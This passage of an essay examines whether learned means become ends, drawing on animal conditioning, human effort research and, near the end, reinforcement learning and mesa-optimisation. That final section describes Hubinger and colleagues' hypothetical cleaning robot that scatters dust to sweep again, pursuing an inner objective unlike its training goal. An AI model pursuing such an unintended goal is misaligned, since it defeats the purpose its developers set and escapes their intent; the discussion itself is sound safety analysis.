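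Turning the wheel is evidence that relief from fear is rewarding, but not that fear adds force to other behaviour. In *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961), Brown describes an experiment he ran with Kalish and Farber to test whether it does. On each of four days, they paired a buzzer and a light with a shock seven times for 15 rats. Three times a day, they presented the buzzer and light but fired a toy pistol instead of giving the shock, and measured how hard the rats jumped. The rats jumped harder as the days went by. Another 15 rats received shocks timed so that the buzzer and light would not become a warning, and their jumps did not get stronger. When the shocks stopped, the first group gradually jumped less at the pistol.

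This is much like the knee-jerk that impressed Woodworth, which is stronger when a person clenches a fist. In both cases, activity in one mechanism adds force to another, and the rats needed a learned signal to arouse that activity. Brown also describes a 1952 experiment in which Meryman compared fear with hunger. Rats that had gone 46 hours without food jumped harder than rats that had recently eaten, but fear had a much larger effect. Rats that were both frightened and hungry jumped hardest.

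However, fear does not strengthen all behavior. Young and Brown point out that rats almost entirely stop pressing a lever when a signal for shock appears. So learned fear can motivate an animal to learn a new act, but it can also suppress acts the animal has already learned.

### An old fear in a new place

McDougall could have accepted all of this. He had explained the phobia of running water as an old fear with a new trigger, and Miller's white compartment is a trigger of the same kind. The rats learned to fear the compartment and then how to get out of it, but they didn't have to learn to dislike pain or to want their fear to stop.

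Rats may also fear some places more readily than others. *Fear conditioning and extinction as a function of escape* compared rats that escaped shock by running from a white compartment to a black one with rats that ran the other way. The groups differed reliably only after the shocks ended, when the rats leaving the white compartment ran faster and took nearly twice as many trials to stop running. This suggests the fear in Miller's experiment may not have been entirely acquired. But the other rats had learned to run from black to white, so an inborn dislike of white places cannot be the whole explanation.

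Woodworth could have welcomed the result too, since fear in the white compartment is an aroused mechanism that stimulates other mechanisms, which is how he defined a drive. But Miller's experiment does not show that a learned *activity* can have force of its own. After learning to run through the door, the rats learned to turn the wheel because they were afraid, not because they had come to like running through doors. Unlike a pianist, who wants to be at the piano, a rat already in the black compartment has no reason to return to the white one just to escape again.

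Learned fear may still explain some motives that look more like desires. Young and Brown mention a theory that people who seem to have a drive for money have really learned to be anxious without it, and that being paid relieves them. The accountant might likewise feel uneasy until she finds the forty pounds. This could explain why she finishes the search, but not why she would stay in the job if the ledgers gave her nothing but anxiety.

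### The failure to create a learned hunger

If fear can be learned as a response to a place, perhaps hunger can too. A rat that has often been very hungry in a certain box might come to feel hungry there even after a meal, and then learn new ways of getting food. *Learning and Motivation*, a page from an archive of Miller's work, reports that he later tried to show that hunger could become a learned drive, and failed. In a 1954 report of one such failure, he and A. K. Myers took their rats' learning as evidence of a motive to explore rather than learned hunger. Other experimenters put rats in one box when they were hungry and in another when they were full, then let them choose between the two. The rats showed no sign of having come to dislike the box where they had been hungry.

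These failures show that results for fear cannot be generalised to every other inborn motive. Part of the reason may be that a shock comes suddenly, while hunger builds up over hours and gives the rat no clear moment to associate with the box. McDougall would have liked Myers and Miller's interpretation, since curiosity was already on his list of instincts.

A result about thirst is harder to reconcile with McDougall's theory. *The Acquisition of an Appetite* reports that rats of weaning age do not look for water when they are dehydrated, even though their bodies have been sensitive to dehydration since soon after birth. They have to learn that water relieves dehydration, and a single pairing of the two can be enough. McDougall held that members of a species seek its natural goals without any previous experience of reaching them. These young rats have an inborn need for water, but apparently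 no inborn tendency to seek it when dehydrated. He could still say that the need supplies the force once they have learned what to do, but he would have to give up one of his criteria for an instinct.

### Cues that work as rewards

An animal can also learn to want something that has accompanied food. Suppose a light comes on just before a hungry rat receives each food pellet. The experimenter then stops the pellets and gives the rat two new levers, one that turns on the light and one that does nothing. If the rat learns to press the first lever more than the second, the light has rewarded it for a new act. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. It differs from a learned hunger because the light need not make the rat hungrier.

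This is closer to Woodworth's idea than the white compartment is, because the rat is trying to get something rather than escape. The rat has learned to value the light, which leads it to learn to press a lever. Mill had explained the love of money similarly, by money's association with the things it buys. But the light got its value from food, and the rat may lose interest if food never accompanies the light again.

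*Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026) lists three effects that such a cue can have: animals seek it out for itself, approach it when it appears, and want the reward it signals. Researchers attribute these effects to incentive salience, or "wanting", which a cue acquires when it comes to attract an animal as well as signal a reward. They put "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from "liking", the pleasure of the reward, because either can change without the other.

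### The rats that go to the lever

Researchers can measure incentive salience by sliding a lever into a rat's cage for a few seconds before delivering food, which arrives whether or not the rat presses the lever. When the lever appears, some rats, called goal-trackers, go to where the food will arrive, while others, called sign-trackers, approach the lever itself and may sniff or nibble it as if it were food. Both kinds have learned that the lever predicts food, so *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* (2012) argues that expecting food is not enough to explain sign-tracking.

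Flagel and colleagues found in 2011 that the two responses also differ in the brain. According to *A potential role for the paraventricular nucleus of the thalamus*, this and later work shows that rats need dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the core of the nucleus accumbens to learn sign-tracking and to keep doing it, but not for goal-tracking. In sign-trackers, the burst of dopamine that at first accompanies the food gradually shifts to the lever. In goal-trackers it stays with the food, although they have learned equally well that the lever signals food.

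This evidence is meant to separate predicting a reward from wanting the thing that predicts it. A popular theory holds that dopamine signals how far a reward differs from what the animal expected. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (2026) argues that if dopamine did only this, it should behave much the same in both kinds of rat. But the separation is less clear than it first appeared. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* (2019) found that rats needed D1 dopamine receptors to learn either response, but needed D2 receptors only to learn to approach the lever.

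Recent studies have looked at why the same training affects rats so differently. *Dopamine receptor sensitivity and Pavlovian conditioned approach* (2025) reports that male rats that reacted strongly to a drug acting on D2 receptors were more likely to be sign-trackers. Dopamine is probably not the only chemical involved. In *Activation of basal forebrain cholinergic neurons promotes the attribution of incentive salience*, Rakowski, King and colleagues (2026) activated cells that use another messenger, acetylcholine, before each of eight training sessions. They concluded that this made male rats more inclined to treat the cue as attractive.

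Woodworth and Allport left it unclear why one person becomes interested in an activity and another does not. The sign-trackers show that two animals can learn the same fact from the same training and come to want different things. This makes the difference between the accountant and the man at the next desk less mysterious, though it doesn't explain it. It also gives McDougall some support, since whether a cue becomes attractive may depend partly on a feature of the animal's brain that was there before training.

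### A lever that meant salt

Rats need sodium, and their appetite for it rises sharply when they lack it. Young and Brown describe Curt Richter's finding that rats die within about two weeks of having their adrenal glands removed, because they lose too much salt in their urine. If they have a salt solution to drink, they take several times the normal amount and survive.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used this appetite to test whether a cue's attraction must come from past pleasure. Whenever a certain lever appeared, rats with plenty of sodium got a taste of water as salty as the Dead Sea. They found it disgusting and learned to avoid the lever. The experimenters then depleted the rats' sodium for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, although they had never enjoyed a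 taste that salty.

The rats had learned that the lever went with salt, and their new need for salt made the lever attractive at once. Accumulated memories of pleasure cannot explain this, because the rats had no pleasant memories of the lever. They had not practised approaching it either.

An equation that Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had proposed shows how this might work. In a common type of learning model, an animal stores a value for each cue and revises it gradually when a reward turns out better or worse than expected. On such a model, the rats should have gone on avoiding the lever until they had tasted the salt again and enjoyed it. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the stored value, V, with a positive number, κ, that represents the animal's present bodily state:

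- for a change in how strongly the animal wants something, pull = κ × V;
- for a change from dislike to desire, pull = V + log κ.

If the animal is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and both versions give the stored value. Suppose a food cue has a stored value of 1.3. If the rat has eaten and κ falls to 0.5, multiplying by κ lowers the pull to 0.65. Multiplication cannot make a repulsive cue attractive, because a negative number times a positive one is still negative. The salt cue therefore needs the second version, which adds log κ to the stored value. If the stored value is −1.3 and the lack of sodium raises log κ to 2, the pull becomes 0.7, and the rat approaches.

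The equation describes the reversal well, but the modellers had to choose between multiplying and adding depending on the kind of change they wanted to explain. The equation also applies κ only to cues for the thing the animal needs. A rat short of sodium should not be drawn to a cue for sugar, so it must have stored some record of which taste went with which cue, as well as how good or bad each cue was.

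The brain mechanism is less certain. Robinson and Berridge found more activity in several connected regions, including the nucleus accumbens, when the sodium-depleted rats encountered the lever. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on rats' appetite for salt. Wanting salt and being attracted to a lever that has signalled salt may depend on partly different processes.

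This result illustrates McDougall's theory very well. The rats already knew about the lever, but this knowledge did not draw them to it until they felt a bodily need for salt for the first time. He would have called the knowledge latent machinery and the need for salt the impulse that set it going. But he might not have expected the impulse to make them gnaw a piece of metal that contained no salt.

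### Does the pull outlast the need?

If a cue attracts an animal only while the animal needs what it signals, the cue's power to motivate seems to come from that need. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) traces this idea to Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that a food cue motivates a hungry animal strongly and a full one much less. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* concludes that sign-tracking depends on the animal's bodily state and on the current status of the reward. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* (2020) also supports this view, since its sign-trackers, after extended training, responded less to a food lever once they were full.

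Other experiments suggest that the attraction can survive a loss of interest in the reward. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* (2019) cites three groups of researchers whose results suggest that sign-trackers are less sensitive than goal-trackers to outcome devaluation, but adds that Derman and colleagues have contested this. According to *Extinction of outcome-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer (PIT)* (2025), Derman and colleagues argue that sign-trackers expect the reward and respond to changes in its value. It is therefore unsafe to say that sign-trackers in general want the lever for itself, even when the food has lost its value.

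*Identifying a neurochemical signature of the paraventricular nucleus of the thalamus* (2026) gives the example of the McDonald's golden arches, which can lead someone to seek food when their body does not require any. But the cue may work by reviving an appetite for food, as the smell of chips may do after a large lunch, and McDougall could still call that appetite hunger. To show that the cue had become independent of hunger, one would need a person who wanted to be near the arches and had no wish to eat.

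Addiction is the strongest case for a pull that lasts. Zhang and colleagues describe the theory that repeated use of drugs such as heroin and cocaine makes the brain's dopamine systems overreact for a long time afterwards, which keeps κ high in their equation. A drug cue can then trigger intense "wanting" in someone who no longer enjoys the drug much, expects little pleasure from it, has recovered from withdrawal and wishes to abstain. No ordinary bodily need accounts for this. However, the drug has changed the system that turns cues into desires, which most skills presumably don't do. An addict also usually craves the drug itself, so even this persistent motive is poor evidence that people come to want a cue, or an activity, for its own sake.

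A cue's pull often seems to rise and fall with the appetite behind it, though perhaps not immediately or in every animal. In the salt experiment, the pull reversed when the need for salt arose. This seriously limits how far conditioned rewards can support Woodworth's principle. If the pianist's wish to play were like a hungry rat's attraction to a lever, it should weaken once she no longer cared about whatever playing had brought her.

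### Wanting a thing and wanting to do something

In most of these experiments, a stimulus acquires motivating force. The white compartment frightens the rat, and the lever attracts it. Woodworth claimed that an activity could acquire such force. The difference is easy to miss because animals can also learn to operate a lever, but a sign-tracking rat has not learned a skill with it. The rat treats the lever much as it would treat food. If the pianist were attracted to her piano only in this sense, she might seek it out without wanting to play it.

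Young and Brown report that theorists of acquired drives usually identified them with emotional reactions, such as fear or hope, and rarely with bodily movements. Miller and his colleague John Dollard did include movements, because they thought any learned response could be a drive if it produced strong enough internal stimuli. Young and Brown also describe sceptics who thought psychologists could do without the concept of learned drives. In the sceptics' view, an office secretary has no drive to type, and types because society has repeatedly rewarded her for it.

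Miller and Dollard's idea suggests how a stimulus could motivate an activity. Playing the piano produces sounds and sensations in the fingers. If praise has often followed these, they might become rewarding, as the light does for the rat, and the pianist could then reward herself by playing. Something similar may happen with punishment. Young and Brown describe a theory of guilt on which the first movements of a forbidden act arouse fear, because punishment has followed them before. Stopping and doing something else then brings relief. If the sensations of performing an act can push someone away from it in this way, perhaps other sensations could draw someone towards an act.

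That would make playing attractive in itself, but not quite for Woodworth's reasons. He expected interest to depend on difficulty and to fade as the skill became automatic. If the sound of the piano is only a learned signal for praise, an easy piece that always wins applause should attract the pianist more than a hard one that nobody likes. The sound should also lose much of its appeal after she has played alone for a year.

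One could also offer her a good recording of her own playing. If applause has made the sounds attractive, the recording should satisfy her at least in part. If she would rather stumble through a new piece on a bad piano, she wants to play, and the experiments on cues have not explained that desire.

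## Do people and animals seek to use a skill for its own sake?

Even if the pianist would rather play than listen to herself, she may not be playing for the sake of using her skill. She has probably been praised for years, and it is hard to rule out that she plays to get more praise. That explanation is easier to rule out for a monkey that nobody has praised or rewarded.

In *Learning Motivated by a Manipulation Drive* (1950), Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer reported that monkeys worked mechanical puzzles even though they got no food for it. This was a problem for Clark Hull's theory, which had dominated American research on motivation. According to the textbook page *Competence motivation*, Hull held that all motivation reduces some uncomfortable state, such as hunger or thirst, and it is unclear what discomfort a monkey relieves by undoing a latch.

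The result was much less awkward for McDougall, whose list of instincts already included curiosity and an instinct to construct. If neither fitted, he could have added an instinct to manipulate. The experimenters named something close to this in their title, a "manipulation drive".

Woodworth could also cite the monkeys as evidence, but only in part. A monkey has to handle a puzzle before it knows how to solve it, so its skill cannot explain why it first picks the puzzle up. Woodworth could say that a general motive gets the monkey started, as it does with children, and that the skill later becomes a motive itself. One could test this by offering a monkey that has nearly mastered one puzzle a choice between that puzzle and a new one with just as many moving parts. A preference for the old puzzle would support Woodworth, because an impulse to manipulate gives the monkey no reason to prefer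 it and curiosity should make the monkey prefer the new one.

### A general wish to be competent

In 1959 the Harvard psychologist Robert White proposed that people have a basic motive to deal competently with their surroundings, which he called effectance motivation. The Harvard Department of Psychology's *Robert Winthrop White* contrasts this with the emphasis psychoanalysis then placed on sex and aggression. Deci and Ryan (2000) likewise count competence among three basic psychological needs, along with autonomy and relatedness to other people.

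Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) see Woodworth as a forerunner of White, because he wrote about the pleasure of being a cause and counted the push towards activity as part of people's "native equipment". But effectance creates the same difficulty for Woodworth as the monkeys do. If effectance is what makes people play, he would be right about the kicking baby but wrong about the chess player.

A general wish to feel competent can explain why the pianist looks for a piano and not a set of juggling balls. She is good at the piano and cannot juggle, so an hour of playing will make her feel much more competent than an hour of trying to juggle. A person with only this general wish would keep going back to the thing she does best, and would look as if she had a drive for that thing in particular.

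Woodworth's prediction that interest fades as a skill becomes automatic is therefore more useful than the fact that people like what they are good at.

### Easy, hard and improving

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi later developed a similar idea. He used the word "flow" for absorbed enjoyment of an activity, and thought people are most likely to experience it when a task's challenge matches their skill. A climber, for example, may be bored on a gentle slope and frightened on a cliff too hard for her, but lose track of time on a climb she can just manage.

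Flow is closer to self-maintenance, in which an activity keeps itself going once begun, than to seeking. Even if climbers who report the best match between challenge and skill also report the most absorption, this does not show whether they would drive two hours to a rock face. They may also judge afterwards that a climb suited them because they enjoyed it. A better test would be to let people choose between tasks and measure how well they are doing at each.

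Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, let 382 people online choose which of four guessing tasks to practise. Each task had its own family of cartoon monsters, and people guessed which of two foods each monster liked. In the easiest family, one visible feature determined the answer. The second added an irrelevant feature, and in the third the answer depended on two features together. The fourth family's preferences were random, so nobody could learn them. After 15 compulsory guesses on each family, people made 250 more, choosing the family each time.

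The researchers told 196 of the participants to learn as much as they could about all the families for a test. This group made 37 per cent of their guesses on the random family, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. The other 186 had no learning goal, and they made 33 per cent of their guesses on the easiest family. On average, they favoured the task that Woodworth would expect to bore them soonest. Still, 52 of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of the 196 who were told to learn.

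Ten and colleagues then asked what best predicted each person's choices. They gave each family a score:

appeal = (a × recent success) + (b × recent progress)

Recent success is how many of the last 15 guesses were right, and recent progress is the change in accuracy from the earlier part of those guesses to the later part. The weights a and b differ from person to person. Suppose a woman's recent success is the same for two families, but with one she began by guessing at random and now rarely makes a mistake, while with the other her accuracy has been middling throughout. If her b is positive, she should prefer the family on which she is improving.

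The score with both terms predicted choices better than either term alone for 74 per cent of the people without a learning goal and 71 per cent of those with one, excluding 17 people who mastered nothing. This is good evidence that people keep track of their progress, but weaker evidence that they like it. The average weight on progress was only 0.08 in one group and 0.06 in the other, with standard deviations of about 0.64, and a score can predict well partly because some people move away from tasks on which they are improving. About 64 per cent of the people whom progress clearly attracted mastered all three families, compared with 35 per cent of those who mainly sought out tasks they were getting wrong.

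Other experiments support this. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people were more likely to stay with a source of information when they were learning more from it. In a later study, *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), Poli, Meyer and colleagues had 102 four-year-olds guess where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game. The children tended to switch to characters that were newer to them and offered more learning progress.

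Researchers disagree about how to calculate learning progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, propose counting the size of any change in performance, whether up or down, and call for new experiments to decide between the interpretations. By their formula, a chess player who has suddenly started losing might be as keen to play as one who has suddenly started winning.

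Progress is also different from the partial mastery Woodworth had in mind. Many club players reach a certain standard in their thirties and stay there. Their play is effective but far from automatic, so Woodworth would expect them to remain interested. If progress were what attracted them, they should switch to something they could still get better at, such as the guitar. Unless he comes for the company, a player who plays every week for twenty years without improving is therefore better evidence for Woodworth than anyone in the monster game.

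These experiments also do not show that any particular skill has become a drive. The scoring rule counts progress on any family of monsters equally, much as a general curiosity would. The participants also had to complete all 250 guesses for a flat payment of one dollar, whichever families they chose, so their choices show what guided them during the game but not whether they would have given up anything to play it.

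### Can effort become attractive?

People may be able to acquire a taste for difficulty even if they don't begin with one. Robert Eisenberger proposed in 1992 that effort becomes rewarding when rewards repeatedly follow it, and called the result learned industriousness. This is conditioned reinforcement again, with the animal's own exertion as the signal instead of a light. *The pleasure of effort* (Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues, 2025) describes the early evidence that rats and children worked harder and longer at a task if they had previously earned rewards for a hard task rather than an easy one.

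This suggestion goes against most theories, which treat effort as something people try to avoid. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) argue in *The Effort Paradox* that effort is also a source of value. For example, someone who takes the lift at work may climb a mountain at the weekend.

Clay, Mlynski and colleagues tested Eisenberger's idea with adults in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (2022). In their laboratory experiment, 121 people watched a series of letters and pressed a key whenever a letter matched the one shown one, two or three places earlier. Sensors measured how forcefully their hearts were contracting, a sign of effort. For 63 of them, the payment after each block rose with the block's difficulty and with this sign of effort. The other 58 received random amounts. After about 15 minutes, everyone switched to adding numbers and could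 choose from five levels of difficulty. The experimenters told them they would earn nothing more and nobody would see their answers.

People whose effort had earned money chose an average difficulty level of 3.10, against 2.87 in the other group. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for how good people thought they were at mathematics (p = 0.029), but not quite without this adjustment (p = 0.055). The researchers then ran five online experiments with 1,457 people, in which payment depended on difficulty alone. Only two of the five found a significant effect on their own, but the difference across all five combined was 0.22 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.33).

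So the effect is probably real but small. It is impressive that 15 minutes of training had any effect. However, Clay and colleagues acknowledge that people may have learned to associate reward with demanding tasks rather than with effort, and that the training may have only briefly biased them towards hard options. As in the monster game, everyone had to work through the whole task, in this case 50 sums, and could not choose to leave instead.

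The design also provides only limited evidence about Woodworth's principle. The participants practised remembering letters, but the experimenters tested their willingness to do arithmetic. They chose a different task because rewarding people for a task can make them less willing to do it once the reward stops. If the effect carries over from letters to arithmetic, people have acquired a general taste for effort, which cannot explain why one person wants to play chess and another wants to play golf. For the accountant, the two effects might even work in opposite directions. Years of bonuses for difficult audits could make her more willing to try a hard crossword but less willing to look at a ledger on her day off.

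Later results have been mixed. Brooker and Lo Iacono (2025) reanalysed the data from a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues on the same question and reproduced its main results. They report that the original study found limited evidence that people chose harder tasks once rewards for effort had stopped, and mixed evidence that they did so in an unrelated task. The reanalysis makes a mistake in the original analysis less likely, but it added no new participants.

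Kraus and colleagues tested whether people come to enjoy effort as well as choose it. They used much the same training with 194 people, then recorded the activity of a muscle used in smiling while everyone did easy and hard sums for no reward. This muscle was more active after hard sums in people whose effort had earned money than in people who had received the same amounts at random, but its activity did not differ between the groups before or during the sums. The groups also gave similar ratings of how much they wanted to do the next sums and how much they had liked the last ones.

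Kraus and colleagues argue against the idea that people smiled after a hard sum because it was over. Their evidence is that, in the group paid for effort, people with more activity in the smiling muscle on average also reported liking the hard sums more. But their analysis found no reliable link between smiling and liking from one sum to the next within the same person. The ratings of wanting matter most for Woodworth's purpose, and the training made no difference to them.

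The result for physical effort is more clearly negative. *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value* (Stähler, Bieleke and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 34 young adults to hard jumping exercises three times a week and 28 to carry on as usual. Before and after the eight weeks, everyone rode an exercise bike and rated how much they liked exerting themselves, from −5 to +5. When they could choose their own pace, the average rating went from 2.11 to 2.21 in the trained group and from 1.21 to 1.13 in the other. The trained group did not choose to ride any harder either.

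This isn't a strict test of Eisenberger's theory, since nobody received a reward for effort and the training did not improve general fitness. It doesn't test Woodworth's principle either, but it could easily have done so. The trained group got better at jumping, and if the researchers had checked a month later who was still jumping, they would have had some evidence of whether having the new skill made people want to use it.

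Two further results suggest caution. An abstract reproduced by the Behaviorist Book Club reports six failed attempts to repeat a "work ethic" effect, in which pigeons supposedly came to prefer signals that had taken many pecks to obtain over signals that had taken one. Because the effect concerns the signals that follow effort, these failures are not direct evidence against a taste for effort itself. *Breaking Procrastination Down* reports that encouraging feedback during a task made effort feel more rewarding, but that people did not report working any harder.

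### What an injured runner misses

People give up very little by choosing a harder sum. Taking away a favourite activity might reveal a stronger motive. A runner with an injured knee may be miserable for weeks, like Allport's musician without her instrument, and start again before her doctor allows it. Starting early is a form of seeking, since she risks her knee to run.

But she may be missing several things at once. If she runs with a club, she has lost her Tuesday evenings with friends. She may also run to get rid of the day's irritations, in which case she wants relief, like the rats that learned to turn a wheel to escape the white compartment. Or she may think of herself as a runner and feel that she is turning into somebody else. McDougall could easily have explained all three, attributing the first to the instinct to herd together and the last to self-assertion.

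One way to find out why an injured runner misses running is to give back one thing at a time. If she cheers up once she starts keeping time at the club's races, she was missing the company or her place in the club. If swimming improves her mood as much as running did and she stops asking about her knee, she probably wanted relief. If she has her friends, her good mood and her place in the club, and still envies people she sees running, something about running itself seems to attract her.

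Even that would not quite fit Woodworth's principle, since an experienced runner hardly has to think about how to run. She might long for the sensations of running or for a faster time, neither of which is the same as wanting to use a skill that still needs work. Her longing might also be closer to a compulsion, like the urge some patients felt to press a useless pedal. Asking whether she would be glad to lose the wish to run might help show whether it is a compulsion.

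Games make a better test. A chess player whose club has closed can still play strangers online under a false name, which removes the company and most of the glory. If he does this every night, he is seeking either chess itself or at least some sort of contest. The earlier comparison with bridge would help show which one.

### A drive for chess or a drive for competence

An experiment could make this comparison from the beginning. Suppose an experimenter teaches people two new board games, which they play alone against a computer. She adjusts the computer's strength so that everyone wins about half the time at both games, and she keeps each person's scores private. She then picks one of the games at random for each person, lets them play it as much as they like for two weeks, and withholds the other.

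At the end she offers them time on either game, or on a third game they have never played, with the computer again set so that they will win about half the time. They have to earn each minute by copying columns of figures. Anyone who would rather leave can go home immediately with the same pay.

If people want only to feel competent, the game they have been playing should have satisfied them, and the withheld game should have no special appeal. If they want a change from that game, the new game will appeal to them at least as much as the withheld one. If they want to make progress, the new game should appeal to them more, since beginners usually improve fastest. Woodworth's principle predicts that they will copy the most figures for the withheld game, because their skill at it is useless for anything else.

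The experimenter would also need a group that had watched the withheld game for the same number of hours without playing it, in case people just like what is familiar. To test Woodworth's limit, she could repeat the experiment with a game simple enough to learn to play perfectly. If the limit holds, people should work hard for the game while they are still making mistakes, then less and less as they stop having to think. If the preference were as small as the effect in Clay and colleagues' online experiments, she would need about 325 people in each of the two groups she compared to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

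McDougall could still say that people had come to love the withheld game because beating the computer gratified their self-assertion. He would then have to predict, as with the violinists, that meek people would copy fewer figures than proud people in order to play it. If he proposed a different instinct, it would have to be one that another game could not satisfy equally well.

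## How could training give part of an AI system a goal of its own?

McDougall could always look for another instinct behind a person's love of a game. A computer program that learns the same game starts with no curiosity, hunger or self-assertion. If training gave it something like a wish to use its skill, that wish could not come from an inborn impulse. This matters in practice to AI safety researchers because a trained system might pursue a goal its developers never intended. They disagree about whether a learned means can become an end for such a system, and about what it would mean for a program to have an end.

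### A key, a door and a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, chooses an action, and a rule written by the programmers returns a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions by a rule called its policy, which training adjusts to increase the reward. Many agents also store a value for each situation, which estimates the reward still to come. A discount makes later reward count for less than immediate reward.

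Suppose an agent has to pick up a key and then open a door. Opening the door earns a reward of 1, and picking up the key earns none. With a discount factor of 0.9, training eventually gives opening the door a value of 1 and picking up the key a value of 0.9. The agent then heads for the key, although nobody has rewarded it for picking one up, much as a rat will learn to press a lever for a light that has accompanied food.

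The programmers then stop the reward. Each time the agent fetches the key and opens the door, it moves both values a tenth of the way towards what it has just found:

- new key value = old key value + 0.1 × (0.9 × door value − old key value);
- new door value = old door value + 0.1 × (0 − old door value).

The agent reaches the key first, so it updates the key before it finds out that the door no longer pays.

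| Episodes without reward | Value of the door | Value of the key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.03 |

After ten episodes, the agent assigns the key nearly twice the value of the door it opens. The key's value is out of date and is falling toward zero, like the slowly weakening responses by which McClelland explained functional autonomy. Anyone who inspected the agent at that point might mistake this leftover value for a sign that it had come to value keys for themselves.

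The value can also get stuck. If another activity comes to have a higher value, the agent may stop fetching the key, and then it can't learn that the key is useless. The value also gets stuck if the developers switch off learning when they deploy the agent. The values then stay at 1 and 0.9, and the agent keeps fetching the key for as long as the program runs. This is persistence in the weakest sense, since the agent can no longer learn.

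### When a reward of zero changes nothing

Some agents keep going even while learning is switched on. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without storing values for the agent to consult when it acts. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, give the rule for one of the simplest, called REINFORCE. In words, it is:

change in policy = step size × direction that makes the action more likely × return.

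An action's return is the discounted total of the reward that follows it. Suppose a trained agent picks up the key 95 times in 100. While the door gives a reward, picking up the key has a return of 0.9, and the rule makes it even more likely. Once the door stops giving a reward, the return is zero and the rule makes no change, so the agent will still pick up the key 95 times in 100 after ten million unrewarded episodes.

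Programmers often subtract an average of recent returns, so that a return of zero counts as worse than usual. An episode with zero return then makes fetching the key less likely if the agent fetched it, and more likely if the agent did something else. Episodes of the second kind are rarer, but each has a larger effect, so the two effects cancel out on average. The agent's behaviour may drift by chance, but nothing pushes it steadily away from the key.

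The agent keeps fetching the key because nothing in its experience favours doing anything else, so we should not attribute a motive to it. If fetching the key carried a small penalty, or another door gave a reward, the learning rule would start to change the policy.

Fox and Loewenstein point out that policy-gradient methods still need an estimate of value to learn, though they discard it after each episode. Neither kind of agent could respond to a new need at once, the way the salt-starved rats did, because each must first go through the rewarded or unrewarded episodes.

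### The robot that scatters dust

A system that plans could have something more like a goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training searches through the possible settings of a neural network, and it might find a network that also searches for actions or plans. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective, to distinguish it from the base objective on which the programmers train the network.

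They use a simple model to explain why training might produce such a network. Suppose training has 100 units of effort to spend, and each unit of searching ability costs 10. Whatever remains goes into ready-made rules, which have to be divided among all the kinds of situation the network will meet. The network can use its full searching ability in every situation. With x units of searching ability and N kinds of situation, the effort available for each situation is:

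(100 − 10x) / N + x.

If there are 5 kinds of situation, putting everything into rules gives 20 units for each kind, and putting everything into search gives 10. If there are 50 kinds, rules give 2 and search still gives 10. So training should favour search when situations vary widely. Simple rules are enough for noughts and crosses, but chess seems to need search. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions, and they thought in 2019 that many networks were only collections of well-tuned rules.

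Training selects a network for its behaviour without checking its internal objective, so nothing guarantees that this objective will match the one used to train it. For example, an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might have learned to seek doors or to seek red things. The two objectives produce the same behaviour until the agent encounters a blue door. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) restates the argument and applies it to any flexible model trained in small steps to reduce its errors, including one that predicts the next word of a text.

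Another of their examples seems to fit Woodworth's principle. A cleaning robot earns reward for clean floors, but its mesa-objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. In training, pursuing this objective also produces clean floors. Afterwards, the robot finds that it can scatter the dust it has collected and sweep the floor again, and it does so. This would be seeking in the full sense, since the robot does extra work to create a chance to sweep. Scattering dust also defeats the purpose for which the robot learned to sweep, so that purpose cannot explain the behavior.

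Hubinger and colleagues argue that training might turn a means into an end, as in the example of the imaginary robot, because working out why a means is useful takes effort. A child that cared only about spreading its genes would have to realise that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Simply disliking pain takes much less effort. Training might similarly save a network some work by making sweeping its objective, provided that sweeping reliably led to clean floors. This explanation differs from Mill's and Woodworth's because it requires neither an association with pleasure nor any enjoyment of difficulty.

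The argument does not show that a part of the network acquires a goal. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimiser" to mean a whole network that carries out a search, and they warn against taking it to mean a smaller agent inside the network. If the robot seeks chances to sweep, the goal belongs to the robot, and its sweeping routine may have no drive of its own, as McDougall thought of habits.

They also note that once training ends, the network's output no longer depends on the base objective. Allport's phrase about a bond that is "historical, not functional" therefore fits any trained network whose learning has stopped, including one that labels photographs of cats. This suggests that independence from an original reward is weak evidence of a motive.

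### Shards

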